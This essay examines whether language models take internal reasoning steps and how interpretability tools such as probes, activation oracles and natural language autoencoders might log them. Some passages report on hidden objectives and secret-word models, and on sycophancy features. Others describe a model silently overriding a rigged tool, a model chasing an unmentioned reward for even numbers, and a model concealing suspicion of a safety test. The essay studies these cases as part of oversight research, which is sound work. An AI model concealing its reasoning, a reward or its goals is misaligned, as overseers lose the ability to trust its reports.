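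The main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, without believing it. Acceptance guides what she does, has to be reasonably consistent and can concern any subject, so an internal state of acceptance would pass most tests for belief. We can tell the two apart by varying the stakes and the setting, because acceptance changes with a person's practical purposes, while belief changes mainly with evidence. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones is too coarse to detect this difference.

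Probe results also depend on the categories researchers choose. In a model trained on the board game Othello, labelling the squares by colour gives very different results from labelling them relative to the player whose turn it is. One probe for truth worked on affirmative sentences but failed on negated ones, although later probes seem to have overcome much of this problem.

Friedman and Duede would start with behaviour and vary the circumstances, including the wording of the prompt, the tools the model can use and the length of the preceding conversation. The tests should be severe, meaning that a model would almost certainly fail them if the hypothesis were false. They cite a study in which Geng and colleagues asked models about moral and political questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and recorded related choices, such as between disposable and reusable utensils. After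 the models had debated or read about the topic, both their stated opinions and their choices had shifted. The researchers found these shifts without looking inside the models or deciding whether the opinions were real beliefs.

They see a role for internal methods, but think studies of behaviour should guide them. They draw a comparison from neuroscience, where researchers first studied how weakly electric fish react to electrical signals that cover the whole body. The researchers realised that prey produce much narrower signals only after watching the fish hunt. When they tested narrow signals, they discovered a mechanism that filters them. This supports using behaviour to decide what to look for, although the researchers still had to find the filter inside the fish.

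The distinction between belief and acceptance also matters less for reasoning steps than for beliefs. People often reason from assumptions they do not believe, as in a proof by contradiction. If a model accepts, without believing, that Dallas is in Texas and uses this to reach "Austin", Texas is still an intermediate step.

Severe tests are possible inside a model as well. Replacing "spider" with "ant" would almost certainly not change the model's answer from eight legs to six if the swapped component had nothing to do with which animal spins webs. A probe that only reads activations does not provide such a test, so the charge of fragility applies more to probes than to selective swaps. Some behavioural tests are severe too. A model that answers questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in its training text has very probably combined two facts, but its answers do not show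 in what form or order it represented them.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic about internal evidence. They point out that we have less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but complete access to their internal states. They also argue that theories that rely on behaviour face a problem, because a small change in wording can lead a model to behave very differently, which is hard to explain by stable beliefs and goals. Perhaps each conversation involves a different agent with its own beliefs, or the varied answers all serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. They find some evidence of planning in how models play games against others, but regard it as inconclusive.

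This instability is a greater problem for the dispositional description of reasoning than for the claim that a step occurred, because a disposition has to hold over a range of circumstances, while an event only has to happen once. Suppose a model answers "Austin" to one wording of the Dallas question and "Houston" to another. It has no simple disposition to give the right answer, but it could still have identified Texas both times and gone wrong afterwards in the second run.

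### Equal answers that respond differently to evidence

Even a stable answer reveals little about how firmly a model holds it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, distinguish a belief's content, which is what it predicts now, from its weight, which is how many new observations the present prediction is worth. They studied beliefs about a coin, because the correct response to evidence is then known exactly. An ideal observer who starts with no view about the coin and sees k heads in n tosses gives the next toss a probability of heads of

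(k + 1) / (n + 2).

The estimated probability that the next toss is a head is 0.5 after one head in two tosses, and also after twenty heads in forty, but the second estimate has more weight because it is based on more tosses. If the next toss is a head, the probability rises to 3/5, or 0.60, in the first case and only to 22/43, or 0.51, in the second.

To measure weight, the researchers gave a model some initial evidence with a proportion π of heads, followed by m new tosses with a proportion κ of heads. They repeated this with different proportions and fitted

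later prediction = c + aπ + Sκ.

The weight is w = m × a/S, where a is the influence of the old evidence and S is the influence of the new. For an ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more, m is 16, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is correctly 64, the number of earlier tosses.

The researchers gave models the same 64 coin tosses either as a full record or as a summary count of heads and tails. In six models, they selected cases where both forms led to nearly the same estimate, then added the same sixteen tosses to each. In four of these models, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In another, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far. Only one model treated the two forms alike. Across nine models, the 64 tosses carried the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when given as a record and 9 to 151 when given as a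 summary, and the largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

Li and colleagues propose that the models keep no count of the evidence behind an answer and instead recover its weight from the text whenever they need it. Their steering experiment is partly consistent with this proposal. The researchers altered the activations at the end of a record of coin tosses so that the model answered as if the record had contained a different proportion of heads. In two models with eight billion parameters, sixteen new tosses reduced the effect of this change to at most 12% in one and 24% in the other, while over 40% of the effect of real evidence remained. A neutral passage of the same length left the altered answer in place, so the reduction was due to the new evidence and not just the extra text. In a third model, however, the altered answer lasted about as well as an unaltered one.

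The models did much better when they could write out their reasoning. Three models that reasoned before answering wrote down the old and new counts and answered from the total. These models gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67 in either form.

These results mostly support the dispositional view, at least for beliefs. How firmly a model holds an answer is a matter of how it would respond to new evidence, and the researchers could not transfer this firmness by copying activations from the last positions of a long record into a short one. But the results count against any version of the view on which models that give the same answer have the same belief. They also make it harder to attribute a single belief to a model. When one model was told the probability of heads, no amount of evidence changed its estimate under one form of the question, but under an equivalent form the same statement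 counted only as much as 54 tosses.

The steering experiment also supports the view that reasoning consists of occurrent events, because it separates the state that produces an answer now from the dispositions that normally accompany it. In the two smaller models, researchers could induce the answer without its usual resistance to evidence. The proposal that models re-read the text is also a claim about what happens during a run, although Li and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on where weight resides is behavioural. Their task concerns how a model revises an estimate, so it doesn't show whether models take intermediate steps on questions like the Dallas one.

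### When do words like "belief" apply?

Some of the disagreement may be about words. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, asks when words like "belief" are appropriate for a model, and avoids claims about what belief really is. A language model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. Shanahan accepts talk of the knowledge encoded in the model, but finds talk of its beliefs misleading.

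A chatbot at least takes part in conversations. Saying that it thinks you wrote a certain paper is natural, and much shorter than saying that its weights predispose it to produce one string of words in response to another. But if you ask a simple chatbot whether a pot in the room is full of water, it can't go and look. In Shanahan's view, the word "belief" originally applied to people and animals that change what they do after finding something out. The word becomes more apt as a system gains vision, tools and a body. Friedman and Duede note that many current models can search the web and use other software, so the word fits them better than it fits a simple chatbot.

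Shanahan wrote this note partly because readers had mistaken him for a reductionist, and his caution does not imply that models lack internal steps. Anyone who finds "thought" too human can say instead that a state representing Texas helped to produce "Austin", and the same experiments would test that claim. The longer paraphrase about weights can't replace this claim, because the paraphrase would be equally true of a model that had memorised the answer. "Step" is also a less demanding word than "belief", since people talk about the steps a pocket calculator takes without supposing that it can check facts about the world.

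### What the two descriptions predict

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, the kind of arithmetic we use for hours on a clock. Early in training, it solved every problem in its training data but few new ones, because it had memorised the answers. After 10,000 rounds of training, it had learned a general method that also worked on new problems. The researchers found that this method placed the numbers on a circle and added them there.

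The network gave the same answer to a training problem at both stages, but its wider dispositions had changed, since at the later stage it could also solve problems outside its training data. Dispositions and internal procedures often change together, which is why behaviour is evidence about procedures. One can most easily change without the other when a model has a general method but has also memorised a particular answer.

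| What a researcher does | If "thought of Texas" only sums up the model's answers | If Texas was a necessary step in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about other cities | The usual pattern of answers continues | The usual pattern of answers continues |
| Replaces Texas with California during the run | No prediction | The answer becomes "Sacramento" |
| Edits the stored fact so that Dallas is in Oklahoma | No prediction about the capital | The answer becomes "Oklahoma City" |
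| Examines a run where the model wrongly answers "Oklahoma City" | Similar mistakes may occur on other prompts | Either the state was wrong, or the model recalled the wrong capital for Texas |

Li and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Cohen and colleagues that editing a fact in a model does not update other facts that depend on it. The model may store the dependent facts separately instead of deriving them. Alternatively, the edit may have changed only how the model answers direct questions about the fact, not the information it uses in reasoning.

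A dispositionalist could fill the gaps in the table by adding more dispositions. For example, the model may be disposed to answer "Sacramento" if someone replaces the Texas component of its activations with a California one. This disposition gives the right prediction, but it refers to an internal state, what that state represents and how it affects the answer. Once a dispositionalist includes such facts about a particular run, most of the disagreement disappears.

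Describing a model's reasoning as dispositions conflicts with describing it as occurrent events only if someone claims that reasoning is nothing more than dispositions to produce outputs. Otherwise the two descriptions answer different questions. A company that wants to use a model for geography questions needs to know how it would answer thousands of prompts, which it can learn by testing. An engineer might want to know why the model once answered "Oklahoma City" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model may have put Dallas in the wrong state or given Texas the wrong capital. Its answers to other prompts might suggest which is more likely, but the direct evidence is in the activations from the run in which it made the mistake.

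## Could interpretability keep a log of what a model thinks?

The engineer who wants to know why a model once answered "Oklahoma City" could find out more easily if a tool had recorded the model's steps as they happened. Chalmers has proposed building a "thought logging" system that would take the computational facts about an AI system, such as its weights and activations, and produce a running list of its propositional attitudes. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as judging that Dallas is in Texas or wanting to win a game of chess.

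Chalmers traces the project to David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out from those facts what he believes, desires and means. Lewis suggested that each result specify a proposition, expressed by a sentence, that Karl believes or desires, along with the degree and the time. We don't know that much about any person, but we come close with an AI system, so Chalmers treats the task as practical, although he expects it to take decades.

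A complete log would never end, because a system has unlimited implicit beliefs that follow from the ones it stores. Chalmers suggests logging only the most significant attitudes, answering queries about particular ones, or logging only occurrent attitudes. The last option is the most feasible, since a single run has a finite number of activations and a researcher can save them all.

### A log for the Dallas question

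A log for the Dallas prompt might look like this. The layers and credences (degrees of belief between 0 and 1) are invented.

| Entry | Position and layer | Attitude | Content | Credence | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "is", layer 6 | Goal | I complete the sentence truthfully | – | The prompt |
| 2 | "Dallas", layer 10 | Judgement | Dallas is in Texas | 0.97 | Stored knowledge |
| 3 | "is", layer 16 | Judgement | The capital of Texas is Austin | 0.95 | Stored knowledge |
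| 4 | "is", layer 20 | Judgement | The capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin | 0.92 | Entries 2 and 3 |
| 5 | "is", last layer | Action | I write "Austin" | – | Entries 1 and 4 |

The credence in entry 4 is the product of the two credences before it (0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.92), which is reasonable if errors in those two entries are independent and never cancel out.

Chalmers calls the last column "reason logging". It links an earlier attitude to a later one when the first plays a substantial part in forming the second. Without this column, the log would list thoughts without showing which ones led to others, and the quiz contestant's idle picture of Texas would look the same as a step in the reasoning.

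The Dallas experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku supports only part of such a log. It showed that features for Texas were active and that the answer depended on them, but not whether the model held the complete thought "Dallas is in Texas", or with what credence. Even the content of entry 4 is uncertain, because the model may have represented only that "Austin" is the next word. Chalmers finds it tricky to say whether a language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world, though he thinks models can represent at least some of the world's structure.

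### From concepts to propositions and attitudes

A list of active concepts leaves out how they combine. If a lens or a sparse autoencoder shows that *Dallas*, *Austin*, *Texas* and *capital* are all active, the list fits both "Austin, not Dallas, is the capital of Texas" and "Dallas, not Austin, is the capital of Texas". Chalmers illustrates the same problem with "kill humans" and "don't kill humans".

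Even a log of complete propositions would also need to record the model's attitude to each one, such as whether the model judged it true or only supposed it. If a user writes, "In my novel, Dallas is in Oklahoma. What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a good model would answer "Oklahoma City", using "Dallas is in Oklahoma" as an intermediate step. The model would be supposing this, not judging it to be true. If the log recorded it as a judgement, the engineer would look for a geographical error that the model had not made.

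Of the interpretability methods, probes come closest to identifying propositions. Chalmers describes experiments in which researchers gave a model a short text about a miniature world, with sentences such as "The key is in the chest", and trained a probe to detect from the activations whether the chest contained the key. In 2024 Feng and colleagues combined one probe that found the names in a text, another that found the countries, and a third that matched names to countries. The output was a list of propositions such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). This method can distinguish a story where Greg lives in Italy and Ana in France from one where the countries are swapped, which a list of active concepts cannot do.

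However, the researchers had to decide in advance what kinds of proposition to look for, and needed texts where they already knew which propositions were true. A thought log would also have to include thoughts that nobody anticipated. Chalmers adds that probes apply to belief-like states and that it is not obvious how to extend them to goals or probabilities. Even for belief, a probe may be mislabeled. Friedman and Duede point out that a probe for truth might be detecting whether experts widely believe a sentence, since the two labels would match on most training examples.

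Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of targets. The largest one that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, of which about a hundred were active at a time, so a program could record the active ones at every token. Chalmers regards such a "feature log" as a possible first step. The log would be incomplete, since only just over half of London's boroughs seem to have had their own feature. It also could not contain a separate feature for every proposition.

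Some entries in such a log would not record thoughts. One feature is active when the model is being sycophantic, but people can flatter someone without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept. Chalmers says that sycophancy looks more like a behavioural disposition or a character trait than a concept. A "sycophancy" entry could therefore mean either that the model was thinking about flattery or that it was flattering the user.

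A chain of thought already consists of sentences, which often state goals and probabilities. But Chalmers objects that it can misstate the internal process and probably leaves out important parts. It also exists only for systems that reason in writing. Training another kind of model to report its internal states accurately would require solving the original thought-logging problem.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

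Since 2024, researchers have also trained language models to translate activations into sentences. Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, in which a model takes activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such models on a much wider range of tasks.

An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with some additional training. The researcher runs the original model on a text and saves its activations. She then gives the oracle a prompt that contains a question and a row of placeholders. Early in the oracle's forward pass, she adds each saved vector v to the vector h at one of the placeholders, after scaling v to the length of h:

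h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The oracle then writes its answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples. Some asked about an instruction the original model had received, such as what tone to adopt. Others asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. The rest asked the oracle to predict the words just before or after the ones the activations came from. Researchers could mark every answer from the text alone, without knowing what the model had been thinking.

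The important tests therefore use information that is absent from the text. Other researchers had trained 20 versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed a secret instruction they had received in encoded form, the oracle succeeded 59% of the time, but its lead was smaller because the best earlier method reached 52%.

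Karvonen and colleagues also built their own version of the test with invented people, on which earlier methods had done badly. They taught facts about these people to the model under study but not to the oracle. They then ran the model on a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for Maria's favourite food. Oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. Since the oracles had never learned these facts, their advantage must have come from the activations.

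These scores are low for a log, although the oracles may not be the only cause. The models under study answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so they may not have represented the facts firmly. Reading a person's name also wouldn't necessarily make a model retrieve their favourite food.

Oracles are also poor at indicating when their answers are uncertain. Karvonen and colleagues did not train theirs to express uncertainty, and it often answered when its confidence was low. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test of released oracles on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

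An oracle can also use the question to infer an answer that it did not find in the activation. If a researcher asks which U.S. state the model was thinking of in the Dallas run, an oracle that recovers only the word "Dallas" can infer Texas itself. Li and colleagues, who had compared Patchscopes with a text-only baseline, tested this by training a separate model to reconstruct the input text from an activation and then answering questions from the reconstructed text. This method did as well as Patchscopes on half of the tasks, so an accurate description may contain nothing about the model beyond its input text.

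### Descriptions without a question

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. They trained two copies of a model together. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation h and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor R, receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average of

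‖h − R(z)‖².

This formula does not require z to be readable. Without preparation, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They measured success by the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always gives the average activation and 1 if its reconstructions are perfect. The share was 0.3–0.4 after this preparation and 0.6–0.8 at the end of training.

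The resulting descriptions sometimes mention steps the model never wrote down. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator tool on a sum whose answer is 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that result instead of the tool's. An attribution graph supported this account.

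Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used edited descriptions to change the model's behaviour. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They took descriptions of the activation at the end of that code and changed "even is rewarded" to "even is penalised". They then turned the original and edited descriptions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activation at that token. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector.

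The edit did not mention a specific number, so it can't have worked by pushing Claude towards a word in the description. This makes it closer to editing a proposition than swapping "spider" for "ant" would be. But it still replaced one concept with another, and a general impression of being penalised might have made Claude more obedient, whatever it believed about even numbers. A stricter test would keep the same concepts and change only how they combine, by turning "even is rewarded and odd is penalised" into "odd is rewarded and even is penalised".

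### Telling a true entry from a plausible one

The descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model was reading, and further training did not make these errors less frequent. Broad claims are more reliable than specific ones. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser got the subject right but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading descriptions for their themes and confirming important claims by other methods.

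This is a problem for a log of reasoning steps, where the details matter. An engineer who reads that the model is "recalling facts about a southern U.S. state" can't tell whether the state is Texas or Oklahoma.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how well the descriptions distinguish such details. In each comparison, the reconstructor turned two descriptions into vectors, and the one closer to the real activation won. The activation's own description beat descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, the original won only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), about one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected by chance.

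The experiment covers one released model and a sample of 35, and it treats the verbaliser's description as true, although that description may also contain errors. But it tested the easiest kind of claim, which anyone can check against the conversation. Training gives a reason to expect the result, because it never requires a description to rule out a similar but false one.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the reconstructor's vector comes from a model that has just read a description and is in a different state from the one researchers want to explain. If so, a close match shows that reading the description puts a model into a similar state, but not that the original model had the thoughts in the description.

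Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final phase of training in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This works only for claims that that model can check against the text. When they used these rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

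They also tested whether descriptions mention the steps behind a mathematical answer. Qwen3-8B had to answer problems immediately with just a number, and the verbaliser described its activation at the last token before the answer. A judge decided whether the description named a technique plausible for the problem and the model's answer. A verbaliser could pass this test by recovering only the problem from the activation and naming the usual technique, so a pass is weak evidence that the model used that technique.

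The "Based on" column is even harder to fill in, because it records what would have happened if an earlier entry had been different. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B a series of multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right option every time except the last, when it marked a wrong one. They removed the square from the last question to test whether it had caused a wrong answer. A judge tried to determine this from the description alone. The judge's accuracy stopped improving early in training, and no change Bazzani and Mossing made to the method raised it. They suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, researchers would have to fill in this column by intervening on the model.

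### Could the model fill in its own log?

A model that could observe its own states might report them. Researchers can steer a language model by adding a concept's vector to its activations. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Lindsey found in 2025 that models can sometimes report when they are being steered and describe the concept. Because the researchers know which concept they added, they can check the report against it.

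A report is evidence only if the model makes it more often when the concept is present than when it isn't. An experiment therefore has to measure both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, using runs where the researcher asks the same question but adds nothing to measure false alarms. Even a correct report can be misleading, because adding a vector for *ocean* makes a model more likely to output "ocean" whether or not it has detected anything. A report would be more convincing if the model mentioned something unusual before naming the concept.

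A model that sometimes reports injected thoughts correctly has some capacity to do so, but a log needs reliable reports of ordinary thoughts, which may be weaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two more reasons for caution, using the example of asking Claude afterwards whether it suspected that it was in a safety test. Claude could reread the conversation, connect clues that it had not connected at the time, and report a new conclusion as if it were an old one. It might also answer dishonestly.

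Models can also fail to report information that their activations contain. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group and the period of a book, using 32 wordings of the question. For almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so this gap may shrink in more capable models.

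Some evidence supports self-reports. Karvonen and colleagues cite another team's finding that models trained to explain parts of their own computation did so better than a different model could. An activation oracle may have the same advantage, because it is a retrained copy of the model it reads. But that skill comes from training against known answers, and nobody has those for an ordinary thought.

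### How could anyone know that a step did not occur?

Suppose the log for the Dallas run contains no entry about Texas. The model may have answered from memory, or the logger may have missed a step. How likely the second explanation is depends on the logger's error rates. Let p be the probability, before anyone looks at the log, that the model took the step, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Then

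P(step | no entry) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

If p is 0.8, d is 0.7 and f is 0.05, the probability that the model took the step despite there being no log entry is 0.24/0.43, or 56%. With the same figures, an entry would make the step 98% likely. A missing entry can therefore be poor evidence that a step didn't happen, even when an entry is good evidence that it did. Raising d to 0.95 would lower the 56% to 17%.

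Researchers can estimate d by planting known thoughts and counting how many the logger finds, but the result depends on which layers they read. Bazzani and Mossing added concepts at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B. Their basic verbaliser, trained on layer 24, described these concepts more reliably from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24. In an audit of a Claude model with a hidden objective, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions from near the middle of the model referred to the objective, but those from two-thirds of the way through did not. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses an oracle that reads activations from every layer, which reduces this problem.

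Long texts leave another gap in the log, because describing every token takes a lot of computation. To detect whether Claude suspected it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from each response. In one scenario, this method found suspicion less often than Claude expressed it in writing. If a thought is present at 20 of 4,000 tokens, a sample of 50 will miss it about 78% of the time. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it, so sampling was not the only problem.

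Bazzani and Mossing list three reasons a description may omit something. The information may not be in the activations, it may be there but contribute too little to reconstruction for training to reward it, or the verbaliser may not have learned to report it yet. Only the first would mean the thought did not occur. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also distinguishes between a concept being present and an oracle being able to put it into words, and studies oracles that have blind spots for particular concepts.

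Better reconstruction does not guarantee a more complete log either. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, descriptions mentioned plausible mathematical techniques less often late in training, although reconstruction was still improving. A reasoning step may account for very little of an activation's variance. In the J-lens experiments, for example, a small part of a concept's vector had most of the effect on answers. A description that explains 70% of an activation's variance could easily leave out such a part.

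A researcher might do better to test whether the logged steps are enough to produce the answer. She could rebuild the activations from the log alone, substitute them into the run, and check that the model still outputs "Austin" and responds to edits as it did before. If it does, the logged steps are enough. But the model might have reached "Austin" both by recalling it directly and by first identifying Texas. A log that recorded only the direct recall might pass the test even though the step through Texas also took place.
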